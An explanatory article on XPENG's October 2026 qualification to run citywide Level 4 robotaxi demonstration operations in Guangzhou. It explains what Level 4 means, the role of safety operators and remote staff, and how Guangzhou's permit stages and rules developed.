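# XPENG's approval for citywide Level 4 robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou

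## The approval of October 2026 and what is known about it

On 26 October 2026 the Chinese carmaker XPENG announced that it had obtained a new qualification for its robotaxi business in Guangzhou. Its Chinese name is 广州市智能网联汽车应用示范运营资格, roughly "Guangzhou qualification for the demonstration operation of intelligent connected vehicles". It allows XPENG to carry passengers in self-driving cars anywhere in the city on a trial basis.

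A robotaxi is a self-driving car that carries passengers on request. Passengers order one by phone, much as they would with any ride-hailing service. The commercial appeal is that companies eventually won't have to pay drivers. In the early stages, though, they commonly keep a trained safety operator in the car who watches the system and can take over. Two other Chinese companies, Baidu and Pony.ai, were running robotaxis years before XPENG.

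XPENG, which is headquartered in Guangzhou and listed in Hong Kong and New York, mainly sells electric cars to consumers. From July to September 2026 it delivered 118,390 cars and took in 24.28 billion yuan, according to 黄 (2026) in *何小鹏：预计11月月销将首次超6万辆，人形机器人明年二季度对外发布*. It still made a net loss of 870 million yuan (about $130 million) that quarter, Yicai Global reported in *Xpeng Gains Despite Widening Loss in Third Quarter* (2026). Robotaxis are a small and recent part of its business. XPENG announced its robotaxi strategy in November 2025, and the first production robotaxi left the line in Guangzhou on 18 May 2026, as 新浪汽车 reported in *Robotaxi赛道又来狠角！小鹏悠游拿下L4级自动驾驶示范运营资质* (2026).

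Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong province in southern China, is one of the country's largest cities. XPENG develops and builds its robotaxis there and has chosen the city for their first commercial trial, according to Monika (2026), in *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou*. The city has its own permit system for automated cars, and XPENG had been advancing through it since January.

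### What a passenger could do

The service already had a name and a booking system when the approval came. On 8 October XPENG named it 小鹏悠游 (Xiaopeng Youyou) in Chinese and XPENG YOYO in English. The Chinese name combines characters for leisure and travel. According to 新浪汽车's *小鹏Robotaxi正式公布品牌名“小鹏悠游” 下单小程序同步上线* (2026), XPENG chose the English name with foreign markets in mind, because it is short and easy to read in many languages.

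On the same day, XPENG released a mini-program, a small app that runs inside a larger phone app. Anyone in China with an invitation code could register, as TechNode reported in *XPENG names robotaxi service YOYO and opens invitation-based registration in China* (2026). Passengers with a code could order a car only inside a designated part of Guangzhou, according to 快科技's *没有司机的出租车登场！小鹏Robotaxi定名“悠游”打车小程序已上线* (2026). Before the car arrives, the passenger can set the cabin temperature and fragrance and choose a style of music. The car has privacy glass, a reclining "zero-gravity" seat, a large fold-down screen in the back that shows the route or a film, and a voice assistant that controls the air conditioning.

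Before October, the passengers were XPENG employees. XPENG opened internal testing in July, once the whole process worked, from online order to drop-off. Its chairman and chief executive, He Xiaopeng, took the first ride. By early October, XPENG was charging 1 yuan (about 15 US cents) per test ride, mainly to try out the payment process, according to 新浪汽车. The fee therefore does not indicate what YOYO will charge.

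YOYO remained open only to passengers with an invitation code immediately after the approval. XPENG's robotaxi chief, whom the coverage does not name, said this would continue in the first phase of demonstration operation, while the service area would expand step by step. On the day of the announcement, 新浪汽车 noted that internal testing was open only in parts of Guangzhou.

### Whose word it is

Almost everything public about the approval comes from XPENG. The fullest version of the company's text is *小鹏Robotaxi获批L4级示范运营资质 物理AI商业化再进一步* (闫, 2026), which the business site Caijing published with a notice that the item is corporate publicity and that readers should check the contents themselves. In it, XPENG states that it "recently" received the qualification, but does not give the date or name the office that granted it. The company wants to use the trial to test whether the parts of a taxi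 service besides driving work together: how fast the system answers an order, how it sends out cars, how passengers get in and out, and what happens when something goes wrong. It also wants figures on how much of the day each car is in use and what the service costs to run.

The news coverage includes no confirmation from the city. Even the report in the *Guangzhou Daily*, the city's own newspaper, relies on the robotaxi chief and on earlier remarks by He Xiaopeng. The report, which 东方财富网 reprinted as *小鹏Robotaxi获批广州全域L4级示范运营资格* (2026), quotes no city official and mentions no published notice. The obvious offices to ask are the city's bureaus for industry and information technology, public security, and transport. Jost's *Xpeng gets permit for G9 autonomous driving public road tests* reports that all three approved XPENG's 2022 permit to test an earlier car, the G9, on Guangzhou's roads.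 It is not publicly known whether they also handled the 2026 qualification.

Not much follows from this silence, since one of the bureaus may well have posted a notice on its own website that no reporter picked up. XPENG also has good reason not to invent a permit. It repeated the claim to investors with its quarterly results on 16 November, and a listed company takes a serious risk if it lies to its shareholders about such a thing. It is reasonable to accept that the qualification exists and that it covers the whole city in some sense. A permit of this kind normally has conditions, but no source, including XPENG, currently says what they are.

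Several details have not been disclosed. 凤凰网科技, in *小鹏Robotaxi获批L4级示范运营资质，初期凭邀请码体验* (2026), found no fares or fleet size for the Guangzhou service in XPENG's material, and no names or dates for the cooperation with European ride-hailing platforms that He Xiaopeng had talked about at the Paris Motor Show. One partner has been named, the Chinese map company Amap. In the text on Caijing, XPENG also does not give the hours of service, the roads it will use first, how long the qualification lasts, or whether a safety operator has to ride in the car.

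Fleet size is probably the most important of these, because a citywide service with five hundred cars would be very different from one with ten. The only public clue is the number of test rides, which 快科技 put at more than 2,200 by 8 October. Employee testing began sometime in July, so the average was between 20 and 35 rides a day, which a handful of cars could manage. But XPENG may have had more cars than it needed for those rides, or used most of its cars for driving without passengers.

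The ride count is also a poor guide to growth. He Xiaopeng gave it as more than 2,000 in August, and it stood at more than 2,200 on 8 October, but in mid-November, according to 黄, XPENG's figure was again more than 2,000. Either rides slowed sharply after August or, more likely, XPENG kept reusing a round number. Either way, the count doesn't show how many outside passengers YOYO has carried since it began handing out codes.

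### News since the approval

XPENG has since announced changes of two kinds: who may ride, and who sits in the driver's seat.

At the end of October, XPENG planned to begin carrying passengers without safety operators in 2027, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG YOYO Secures L4 Autonomous Driving Demo Permit* (2026). With its results on 16 November, XPENG gave a longer schedule. It would refine the service in Guangzhou for the rest of 2026, offer it to partners in 2027 and expand at scale from 2028, starting abroad.

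On 25 November, the morning of its annual technology day, XPENG announced that it was now carrying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, according to IT之家's *小鹏Robotaxi开启主驾无人载客体验，已获批L4级示范运营资质* (2026). On stage that day, He Xiaopeng said more cautiously that XPENG had recently begun testing with an empty driver's seat and planned to start demonstration operation in that form at the end of the year, according to smoothY蓝波's *何小鹏回应Robotaxi主驾无人载客* (2026). Neither account gives the number of these rides or identifies the passengers.

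XPENG has not said that it has dropped its 2027 target for cars without a safety operator. It may have brought that target forward by some months, but an empty driver's seat does not necessarily mean that the car has no safety operator, since the operator can sit in another seat.

The latest news is from 5 December, when XPENG used its robotaxis to bring long-serving employees and their families to its twelfth-anniversary celebration at its Guangzhou campus. He Xiaopeng announced there that YOYO would open to the public before the end of the month. According to IT之家's *小鹏悠游Robotaxi本月正式对公众开放* (2026), rides with an empty driver's seat were still tests at that point, and the demonstration operation planned for the end of 2026 would cover only some areas. XPENG has not explained whether opening to the public means ending invitation codes or issuing more of them. It also has not announced when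 demonstration operation, as distinct from internal testing, began.

XPENG likes to stress how fast it moved. It counts eight months from road tests with a person in the driver's seat, which it got permission for in January 2026, to the first road tests with that seat empty, and eleven months from the launch of its robotaxi business in November 2025 to the qualification. Both are quick, but they measure how soon XPENG got permission rather than how well its cars drive.

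### The words of the announcement

The Chinese name of XPENG's qualification includes "Guangzhou", "intelligent connected vehicle" and "demonstration operation". In Chinese law and policy, an intelligent connected vehicle is any car with automated driving and data links. The headline terms "Level 4", "robotaxi" and "citywide" are not in the name. They come from the second half of the sentence in which XPENG explained the qualification, where the company describes what the qualification allows it to do. They could still be accurate, and the document itself may well contain them, but each has a technical or legal meaning that is narrower than it sounds.

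Level 4 is a grade of automation in which the system does all the driving within set conditions and, if something fails, reaches a safe state without human help. Those conditions, called the operational design domain, are the roads, weather, speeds and hours for which the maker designed the system. A car can therefore be Level 4 on dry city streets by day but not in a typhoon. The grade describes what the maker designed the system to do, so a Level 4 car may still have a safety operator on board.

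"Demonstration operation" is a stage in a permit system. It comes after road testing and after demonstration application, a stage in which test vehicles carry people or goods on a trial basis. Ordinary commercial operation comes later. Demonstration operation therefore falls between the show for visitors that "demonstration" suggests in English and the normal taxi business that "operation" suggests.

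In *小鹏获批广州全域L4级Robotaxi示范运营资质*, 郑 (2026) says the word "citywide" (全域) sets XPENG apart, contrasting it with the local testing permits that most companies hold. The word describes where XPENG may run the service. XPENG decides where passengers can get a car, and in October that was only part of the city.

XPENG also says the car drives using cameras and a neural network, without lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, or high-definition maps, which record lanes, signs and kerbs to the centimetre. Baidu and Pony.ai rely on lidar and detailed maps, so their road records are not direct evidence of how well XPENG's design works.

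The announcement mentions safety only once, in passing, saying that XPENG will expand the service while ensuring safety. It gives no figures for crashes or for takeovers, when a human takes control from the system. Someone at the city presumably reviewed such evidence before granting the qualification, but the announcement does not specify what they reviewed or what they considered good enough.

XPENG announced that it had qualified to operate a taxi service, but said in the same text that it does not plan to run large fleets. It wants to sell cars, software and services to other companies, which would operate the fleets and give XPENG a share of their commissions. Under that plan, the Guangzhou service is mainly a way to demonstrate the product to potential buyers, and the passengers with invitation codes are helping XPENG to prove it.

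## What Level 4 means, and when the safety operator leaves the car

XPENG describes YOYO as a Level 4 service. The number comes from the driving automation scale in J3016, a standard published by the engineering association SAE International and used by carmakers around the world. China has its own version, the national standard GB/T 40429-2021, in force since March 2022. Both run from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the system can drive wherever and whenever a person could. The two standards largely agree, and China counts a car as automated from Level 3 upwards, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

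### Who drives, who watches and who responds

The levels differ in whether a person or the system does each of three jobs: steering and controlling the speed, watching the road and reacting to it, and taking over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Engineers call the third job the fallback.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person |
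| 1 | System does one, person the other | Person | Person |
| 2 | System | Person | Person |
| 3 | System, within set conditions | System | Person, after an alert |
| 4 | System, within set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, in all conditions | System | System |

The table follows J3016. In the Chinese standard, the driver and the system share the job of watching the road at the three lowest levels, but the driver remains responsible, as in J3016.

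Level 2 is what most carmakers now sell as driver assistance. A good Level 2 car can follow a route across a city, change lanes and turn at junctions, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and be ready to correct the system without warning. However well the car drives, it remains at Level 2 if it needs this supervision. In Electrek's *XPeng (XPEV) rolls first mass-produced robotaxi off the line, a China first* (2026), the site's editor, Fred Lambert, recalls being impressed by the Level 2 version of XPENG's driving software when he tried it in China that April, though he was still the driver, even if he had little to do.

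Level 3 still relies on a person, who may stop watching the road but must stay awake, in the driver's seat and ready to respond to an alert. Someone who has been reading messages needs several seconds to work out what is happening outside, so the Chinese standard requires the system to keep driving for a while after the alert. If nobody responds, the system must take steps to reduce the danger, such as slowing down.

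A Level 4 system can't rely on a human to take over. It has to detect its own failures and bring the car to a safe state, which J3016 calls a "minimal risk condition". Usually this means stopping where other traffic is unlikely to hit the car. The system can therefore drive with sleeping passengers or with nobody in the car.

All of this applies only inside the car's operational design domain, the conditions its maker designed it for. A Level 4 car's domain can be as small as a single car park at walking pace on dry days or as large as a whole city in the rain. Internet Info Agency wrote in March that XPENG's Level 4 car could drive without human intervention "in most environments", but Level 4 does not imply such a wide domain. Future Transport News' *XPENG rolls out first mass produced Robotaxi in Guangzhou* comes closer to the definition with "defined conditions". XPENG's announcements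 about YOYO do not give those conditions, so an outsider can't tell, for example, whether the company means the car to keep driving through a summer downpour in Guangzhou.

### A blocked lane in heavy rain

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour along a city street in heavy rain. A broken-down delivery van blocks the lane ahead, and the car can only get round it by crossing a solid line.

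In a Level 2 car, the driver should already have seen the van. The system may brake for it, steer round it, or miss it because water has blurred a camera. It may also switch off with a chime. Whatever the system does, the driver has to judge whether it is right and take over if it isn't.

In a Level 3 car, the person in the driver's seat may be watching a film. When the system detects that rain or a blocked lane exceeds its limits, it alerts the person and slows down. The alert has to come early because a car at 50 km/h covers nearly 140 metres in ten seconds. The person then takes the wheel and decides whether to cross the lane line.

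A Level 4 car has to handle the situation itself, without ever needing a passenger to drive. If the rain is within its operational design domain, it slows down, stops behind the van and looks for a safe and legal way past. It may contact the operator's staff for advice about the solid line, and it can wait for the answer because it has already stopped. If the rain is too heavy for the system, the car pulls over at the first suitable place, switches on its hazard lights and ends the trip there.

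A safe state is safer than continuing to drive, but it still carries some risk. If the street has no room to pull over, the car may have to stop in the lane behind the van, where a driver approaching in poor visibility could run into it. Safety depends heavily on how often a car has to make such a stop and how well it chooses the spot, and two Level 4 cars can differ widely in both.

### A grade for the design

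Because the level expresses the maker's intention, J3016 states that no set of tests can conclusively establish it. The standard also sets no minimum safety requirement. A car can therefore be Level 4 by design before anyone has tested it on a road, and the label does not show that it drives safely.

When the first production car left the line in May, XPENG (2026) said it had "engineered" the car "to L4 autonomous driving standards". This is a fair description of the design, but "standards" could mislead because it suggests that the car had met a required quality of driving.

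Under J3016, a test car with a Level 4 system remains Level 4 even if a test driver supervises the whole trip. The operator is there because nobody yet knows whether the system is good enough to do without one. XPENG's use of operators therefore doesn't prove that it has exaggerated the level, though a Level 4 classification also doesn't prove that its cars could run safely without them.

Pony.ai was already running a commercial robotaxi service in Guangzhou's Nansha district around June 2022, with a safety driver behind the wheel. It began charging for rides in cars without one about a year and a half later, in January 2024, according to GDToday's *Inside a futuristic driverless taxi in Guangzhou* (2024). Tesla moved faster in Austin, Texas. Electrek reports that it opened its service there in June 2025 with safety monitors on board and started adding unsupervised cars in January 2026.

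A passenger can learn more from the safety operator's departure than from the Level 4 label. While the operator is in the car, a smooth ride may be due to the system alone or to the system with the operator's corrections. Once the operator leaves, the company relies on the system's own fallback while carrying members of the public.

### Out of the driver's seat

XPENG has been removing safety operators from its robotaxis in stages, starting on private ground. In February 2026, Tingting, a senior director for its autonomous driving products, posted a video of the GX robotaxi driving itself around a campus with nobody in the driver's seat (Internet Info Agency, 2026). On public roads, XPENG still had a person at the wheel.

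That changed with a permit from Guangzhou, which XPENG announced on 27 August. It authorises the company to carry out "remote testing", the city's category for road tests with an empty driver's seat and remote supervision. The permit covers designated test roads of grades 1, 2 and 3. Internet Info Agency (2026) translated these as "Level 1, 2, and 3 testing roads", which could be mistaken for levels of automation, especially as the same report mentions automation from Level 2 to Level 4. Chinese uses the same character, 级, for both scales, but the grades rank Guangzhou's roads and have nothing to do with a car's level of automation.

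The employee rides up to that point almost certainly had an operator at the wheel, because XPENG did not announce its first passenger rides with an empty driver's seat until 25 November.

XPENG's announcement does not specify where the operator now sits. The most direct source, Sina Finance's *小鹏主驾无人的Robotaxi，普通用户现在能约到体验吗？* (2026), places the operator in the front passenger seat. It is a weak source because, according to a notice at the end, an AI system wrote it from public information. However, XPENG's wording supports it. The company described November's rides as 主驾无安全员, "no safety operator in the driver's seat", but for its 2027 goal it omits 主驾 ("driver's seat") and refers only to having no safety operator. If the November cars had carried no operator at all, XPENG would have reached its 2027 goal early and would surely have announced it.

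Test rides with an empty driver's seat therefore most likely have an operator in the front passenger seat. On other YOYO rides, the operator probably still sits at the wheel. XPENG has not said what share of rides uses each arrangement, so a passenger with an invitation code could get either.

Moving the operator from the driver's seat to the passenger seat means XPENG is trusting the system with more of the driving than it did in the summer. An operator at the wheel can steer round a hazard, but one in the passenger seat can't reach the pedals and normally has little more than a button that stops the car. The operator can also help passengers and deal with the police after a crash. XPENG has not described the controls its operators have.

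XPENG's target date for removing the safety operator has become vaguer. In its May release, XPENG aimed to operate without an "on-site safety officer" by early 2027, a target Lambert called ambitious. On the second-quarter earnings call on 24 August, XPENG (2026) said it aimed to offer passenger service without a safety operator in the car "next year", and the October announcement kept to that. The change may mean a delay or just looser phrasing. A 2027 start would come roughly two to fourteen months after the October qualification. Two months would be much faster than either Pony.ai or Tesla, while fourteen would fall between them.

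The target may also be partly out of XPENG's hands, since the city might have to grant a further permit first.

Some of XPENG's language makes its goal sound larger than it is. In its May release, the company refers to "fully autonomous operations", and Caixin's *XPeng Wins Permit for Robotaxi Tests as CEO Sees Full Autonomy* (2026) reported that in March He Xiaopeng predicted "full autonomous driving" within one to three years. In both standards, "full" automation means Level 5, a car with no limits on where or when it can drive. XPENG's plan for 2027 is a Level 4 car with no employee inside.

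### What staff can do from a distance

After the operator leaves the car, the service still relies on people, some of whom work from an office. On the August call, He Xiaopeng announced that XPENG had finished developing a "cloud remote takeover platform". *已实现L2至L4能力贯通！小鹏官宣进入主驾无人关键道路验证* (实时速报, 2026) reports that staff use such a platform to monitor the cars in remote testing and to take over remotely.

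"Take over" could mean remote driving or remote assistance, which J3016 treats separately. In remote driving, a person at a screen steers, brakes and accelerates the car through a data link. In remote assistance, the car still does all the driving, and the person supplies information or advice when it gets stuck. For example, staff might confirm that the van ahead has broken down and approve a route across the solid line. The car then determines when the gap is large enough and how to steer through it.

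Remote driving is much harder to do safely. A person commonly needs about a second to react to something unexpected, and in that time a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 14 metres. A delay of a fifth of a second in the video and control signals adds almost 3 metres. The picture may also freeze, or the connection may drop in a tunnel. Remote driving can still be useful at low speed, for instance to move a stranded car out of a junction, but it would be close to useless for avoiding a child who runs into the road.

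The difference between remote driving and remote assistance also affects the level. If the finished service needed a remote driver to rescue a failing car, the system would be Level 3 under J3016, because a person would be the fallback. A Level 4 car has to reach a safe state even if the connection is dead and nobody in the control room responds. It can still use remote assistance, because it can stop and wait for help.

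XPENG has not said which of the two its platform provides, and it could well provide both. It also has not said how many cars each remote employee looks after. With one employee per car, XPENG would still pay one person's wages for every car. It saves money only when one person can look after many cars, which depends on how rarely the cars need help.

### One model for several levels

On the day of the remote-testing announcement, XPENG also claimed to have connected Level 2 with Level 4. Both its robotaxis and its consumer cars use its second-generation vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images into driving actions. According to 实时速报, the Level 4 robotaxi uses the full version of a shared technical base and Level 2 cars use a distilled version, so XPENG doesn't have to develop two separate systems. A distilled model is a smaller model trained to imitate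 the original, which lets it run on weaker chips.

Much of this is plausible. A cyclist who wobbles into the lane looks the same from a private car as from a robotaxi and calls for the same response, so whatever the model learns about recognising and avoiding the cyclist is useful at both levels. Electrek reports that the robotaxi and the consumer version of the GX have the same four chips, driving software, steering system and "six-layer" safety architecture. XPENG sells the consumer version as a Level 2 car and runs the robotaxi as a Level 4 car, which is consistent because the level depends on who provides the fallback.

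"One model" is a loose description, though. XPENG's models are better described as a family with a common origin. The version for weaker chips is a different, smaller network. On 25 November XPENG announced that the robotaxi would be the first to receive a further model, VLT, for understanding complicated scenes and planning several steps ahead. Consumer cars are to get these abilities later, according to 快科技's *小鹏Robotaxi再放大招！终端市场定制车型YOYO01官宣：2027年发布* (2026), so the Level 4 car will have software that the Level 2 cars lack, at least for a time.

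The larger difference is in what happens when something breaks. In a Level 2 car, the driver is the backup. If the electric motor that assists the steering fails, the driver can still turn the wheel by force, and can still brake by pressing the pedal firmly. A car with nobody at the wheel needs a second way to steer and brake, a second power supply, and a second computer to control them. Global China EV's *XPeng plans 2026 rollout of three L4 robotaxis using pure vision ADAS* reports that XPENG's robotaxis have backups for perception, steering, braking, communications, energy and computing.

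The Level 2 family version of the GX has the same backups, partly because it uses steer-by-wire, in which electrical signals replace the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the front wheels. If the electronics failed completely, even an attentive driver could not steer the car. A steer-by-wire car therefore needs a backup at any level of automation, and XPENG can spread the cost over every GX it sells.

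Backup hardware protects against broken parts, but it helps less with software mistakes, because two computers running the same network will probably make the same mistake. Extra cameras do not help much if heavy rain obscures all of them at once. A Level 4 system has to detect when it cannot handle a situation and stop the car, preferably using a simpler program that still works when the main model has gone wrong. XPENG's announcements do not describe how its robotaxi does this.

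Experience with consumer cars can't fill this gap. Lambert describes XPENG's strategy as a bet on testing the hardware in millions of private cars while preparing the same platform for robotaxis. XPENG can learn from those cars whether a camera survives three winters and how often drivers feel the need to intervene. But when a driver intervenes, XPENG can't observe whether the car would have stopped safely by itself. It has to practice the fallback in dedicated tests and in robotaxis.

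On its November results call, XPENG also named Level 4 in consumer cars as the final goal of its driver assistance, 黄 reported. If the company is right about its hardware, a GX already on the road might need no new parts to reach Level 4, but XPENG could no longer rely on the owner to watch the road.

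## Demonstration operation as a stage in Guangzhou's rules

A Level 4 design does not entitle XPENG to put its robotaxi on a public road. The city gives that permission in stages, and the October qualification is for a late one, demonstration operation. Chinese cities divide the stages in slightly different ways, but most follow roughly this order:

| Stage | What the company does | What it adds |
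|---|---|---|
| Closed-course test | Drives through set scenarios on a fenced site | A check of basic driving |
| Road testing | Tries the driving system on designated public roads | Ordinary traffic |
| Demonstration application | Carries people or goods on a trial basis | Passengers |
| Demonstration operation | Runs a transport service on a trial basis | Customers, and usually fares |
| Commercial operation | Runs a regular service | An end to trial status |

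The closed-course test takes place on a fenced site, where examiners can send a dummy pedestrian into the road twenty times without endangering anyone. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), XPENG's current robotaxi, the GX, passed such a test, run by an outside organisation, and obtained its road-testing permit.

Road testing is meant to show how well the car drives in real traffic, among cyclists and lorry drivers. Once the car carries passengers, the company also learns whether it stops where people can get in, and how they react when it hesitates too long at a junction. Running a service adds business problems, such as too many orders at six in the evening and too few at three in the afternoon.

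### Application and operation

Demonstration application and demonstration operation are easy to confuse, even in Chinese. The city of Xiamen's 2026 draft rules, 厦门市工信局's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）*, define both as pilot or trial activities in which intelligent connected vehicles carry people or goods on designated sections of public road. The definition of demonstration operation adds only the characters 运营类, meaning "of the operating kind". Chinese speakers use 运营 for running something as a service, and 运行 for a machine or train that is running. A car that takes volunteers around a fixed loop would therefore probably count as demonstration application, and a car that answers customers' orders as demonstration operation.

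Other cities describe demonstration operation more openly as commercial. Chongqing's enacted rules, published in Chongqing Daily (2022), treat it as a road-transport business on a trial basis. An earlier draft from Shanghai's transport commission, 上海市交通委员会's *上海市智能网联汽车示范运营实施细则(试行)（征求意见稿）*, called it "commercial trial operation".

Under Nanjing's draft rules, *南京市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用与商业化试点管理实施细则（试行）（征求意见稿）*, a company that charges passengers moves from demonstration application to a "commercial pilot". The next stage is commercial operation, for vehicles that have passed testing and meet the transport industry's operating requirements. The definition of this stage omits the words "pilot" and "trial", but still limits the vehicles to designated roads.

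Shanghai is also revising its general rules. The draft, 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法（修订稿）*, again makes commercial operation a separate stage after demonstration operation. The city would supervise a company more or less strictly depending on its stage, the car's level of automation and the risk of the road.

None of these stages alone determines whether anyone from the company is in the car. In Shanghai's Pudong district, separate rules for cars with no driver or safety operator on board apply from road testing through to commercial operation, according to an English translation from the Shanghai Municipal People's Government (2024). A car without an operator can therefore be at the first stage on public roads, and a car with one can be in demonstration operation. XPENG's progress towards cars without an operator is likewise separate from its progress through the permit stages, though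 it often announces the two together.

These texts come from other cities and don't apply in Guangzhou, and most are drafts. In all of them, though, the stage after demonstration application is a trial of commercial operation. Demonstration operation very likely means the same in Guangzhou, since XPENG plans to use the qualification to study costs and ways of making money.

Guangzhou's own term is slightly different, though. The full name of XPENG's qualification includes 应用示范运营, literally "application demonstration operation", which combines the names of the two stages. The city may have merged the stages, which would explain why the company's account on Caijing, by 闫, goes from road testing straight to the demonstration-operation qualification without mentioning a permit for demonstration application. XPENG could also have obtained such a permit without announcing it.

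It is also unclear why XPENG could charge a test fare of 1 yuan weeks before it announced the qualification. Guangzhou may allow a token payment at an earlier stage, or may not count rides by a company's own staff as commercial. Or XPENG may already have had the qualification by then.

### Where Guangzhou's rules come from

China's national rules do not cover demonstration operation. The ministries of industry, public security and transport issued them in 2021 as document 工信部联通装〔2021〕97号, whose title mentions only road testing and demonstration application. The draft for comment, 工业和信息化部's *智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理规范（试行）（征求意见稿）*, defined only those two activities and left provinces and cities to write detailed rules and organise the trials.

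When the ministries added demonstration application to their rules, they were partly catching up with the cities. Their first rules, from April 2018, covered only testing. By the time they revised them, cities had issued more than 400 test plates, and Guangzhou was one of several places already trying out automated cars with passengers or goods. Guangzhou and Changsha also allowed tests with nobody in the driver's seat. The explanatory note, 工业和信息化部's *《智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理规范（试行）》（征求意见稿）编制说明*, presents the addition as a response to this demand.

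Demonstration operation seems to have developed in the same way, with cities going further than the national text. Xiamen's 2026 draft cites the 2021 rules as its basis, so those rules were apparently still in force.

Guangdong province added its own measures in 2022 (粤工信规字〔2022〕4号). Draft rules from Shantou, another city in the province, cite both the national and the provincial texts (汕头市人民政府, *汕头市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则（试行）（征求意见稿）*). The provincial measures also apply to Guangzhou, but the city had started writing its own rules earlier. In May 2020, its gazette published guidance on road testing from the city's transport, industry and police bureaus (广州市人民政府, 2020).

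The term "demonstration operation" in XPENG's qualification goes back to two policy papers that Guangzhou released on 14 July 2021. One is a policy statement on introducing "application demonstration operation" area by area, and the other is a work plan for doing so. Both concern "mixed" traffic, in which automated cars share the road with human drivers. Gabriella's *Guangzhou greenlights autonomous vehicles for pilot operation* describes them as the basis of a pilot system. The city began with Nansha and Huangpu districts and wanted taxis, ride-hailing cars, buses and goods vehicles to go first, according to China Daily's *Guangzhou OKs automatic driving in pilot zones*.

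The work plan set out five stages for expanding the pilot as a whole by 2025, separate from the stages a company passes through. The pilot would add more kinds of vehicle, a larger share of automated cars and closer links between cars and roadside equipment. China Daily's *Huangpu to pilot mixed driving environment* (2021) reports that the pilot could move to its next stage only after a large proportion of the automated vehicles had gone 180 days without a safety accident and the city had evaluated the results. This requirement applied to the pilot, so it does not show that XPENG needed 180 accident-free days for its own permit.

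Nine further policies filled in the details. *2024广州智慧城市基础设施与智能网联汽车协同发展白皮书* (2024), a white paper from the city office in charge of new urban infrastructure (广州市新型城市基础设施建设试点工作联席会议办公室), lists four on admission to the scheme, three on operation and two on evaluation. Their subjects include a guarantee fund, the management of safety operators, and data standards. The list doesn't give the policies' requirements, so although it shows that Guangzhou regulates safety operators, it doesn't show whether each car must have one.

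Huangpu also wrote its own guidelines in 2022, with requirements for operators and vehicles. By February 2023 it had issued a single qualification notice, according to China Services Info's *Huangpu to add 30 new test roads for intelligent connected vehicles* (2023). So a company could get approval from a district, at least in those years. The name of XPENG's qualification begins with 广州市, "Guangzhou City", which suggests XPENG got its approval from the city.

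Guangzhou's legislature drafted a regulation on intelligent connected vehicles because policy papers are a rather weak legal basis for a taxi service. *Guangzhou drafts rules for self-driving* (China Daily, 2024) reported that August that the regulation would support the vehicles' use at airports and ports, on highways, and in public transport and taxis. It took effect on 28 February 2025 and commits the city to promoting areas where human-driven and automated cars share the roads, according to *Pony.ai launches robotaxi routes in Guangzhou* (Qiu, 2025). Under a later three-year action plan for the car industry, city departments must implement the regulation thoroughly and improve conditions for testing, demonstration and operation, according to SMM, a metals-market news service.

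XPENG received its qualification about twenty months after the regulation took effect, and after the 2021 work plan had reached its final year. The qualification's name still matches the 2021 wording. Most likely, the city kept the old category and now runs it under the regulation, possibly with newer detailed rules. XPENG has not said which document the city approved it under.

### What conditions probably apply

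The conditions of XPENG's qualification are not publicly known, including the test mileage it had to complete, the insurance it must carry, the data it must report, how long the qualification lasts and what would lead the city to suspend it. Other cities' rules are only a guide to what such a permit usually involves. Shantou's are probably the closest guide, because they fall under the same provincial measures.

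Several offices normally share the decision. In Shanghai's earlier draft, the transport commission works with the city's industry commission, police and road-transport administration. An outside organisation receives the application and checks the company, its partners, the vehicles and the staff. A successful applicant gets a notice and a certificate. Xiamen's industry and information technology bureau coordinates the daily work, while the transport bureau manages demonstration operation and the traffic police issue temporary number plates and deal with accidents.

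Shanghai checks both the company and its vehicles. Guangzhou's road-testing permits also cover individual cars. By June 2024 the city had issued them for 415 vehicles belonging to 15 companies, according to its white paper. If demonstration operation works the same way, XPENG would need approval before adding cars to meet rising demand, so the company's qualification would be little guide to the size of its fleet.

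Each stage usually adds requirements to those of the stage before. Under Hangzhou's draft guide, *杭州市智能网联车辆测试与应用工作指南（征求意见稿）*, a company that wants to do road testing needs its own procedure for evaluating the driving system, a platform for monitoring its cars remotely in real time, protection against hacking, and a recorder that lets it reconstruct incidents. It also has to sign a contract with an authorised outside body, which collects test data and supervises the company day to day. An applicant for demonstration operation has to meet all of these conditions and further ones about running a transport service.

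Under Shanghai's new draft, a public platform would collect data and monitor the cars. If Guangzhou has a similar arrangement, officials there may have detailed figures on XPENG's driving that the public has never seen.

The Shantou municipal government's *道路测试与示范主体、驾驶人及车辆相关要求* requires a company to have compulsory traffic insurance and at least 5 million yuan (about $750,000) of accident liability cover for each vehicle. The company can provide a guarantee for the same amount instead of the liability cover. The yearly premium would be much lower than the amount covered. Another text from the same government, *道路测试与示范应用主体、驾驶人及车辆相关要求*, requires more generally that a company have enough money to compensate people for injury and damage. Guangzhou's guarantee fund presumably serves a similar purpose, but its size and rules are unclear.

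The organisation that applies for the permit is generally liable for the trial. In Shantou, several companies can apply together if they sign an agreement on who pays for harm to others. Hangzhou goes further by making two companies jointly responsible to outside parties for safety and service when one supplies the automated cars and the other holds the transport licence. An injured passenger would then not have to work out whether the software or the dispatching was at fault before making a claim.

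XPENG appears to be the applicant in Guangzhou, since it describes the qualification as its own. If so, it would be the obvious company to hold responsible for a YOYO crash, although the police and courts would still have to determine who caused it. If a partner later took over the service, that partner might need its own qualification.

### Selling the car and running a taxi company

The October qualification is a city permit to run Level 4 robotaxis, not approval of the car itself. In China, a manufacturer needs national approval from the industry ministry, called product admission, before it may produce and sell each model. XPENG sells the consumer GX as a Level 2 car, so that version must have product admission. The city permit doesn't allow XPENG to sell a private buyer a GX that drives itself without the owner's supervision.

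Cities do consider national approval. Xiamen's industry bureau, for instance, must check a vehicle's status in the ministry's records before the vehicle goes on the road. XPENG has not said whether the robotaxi version of the GX has its own national approval or relies on test plates.

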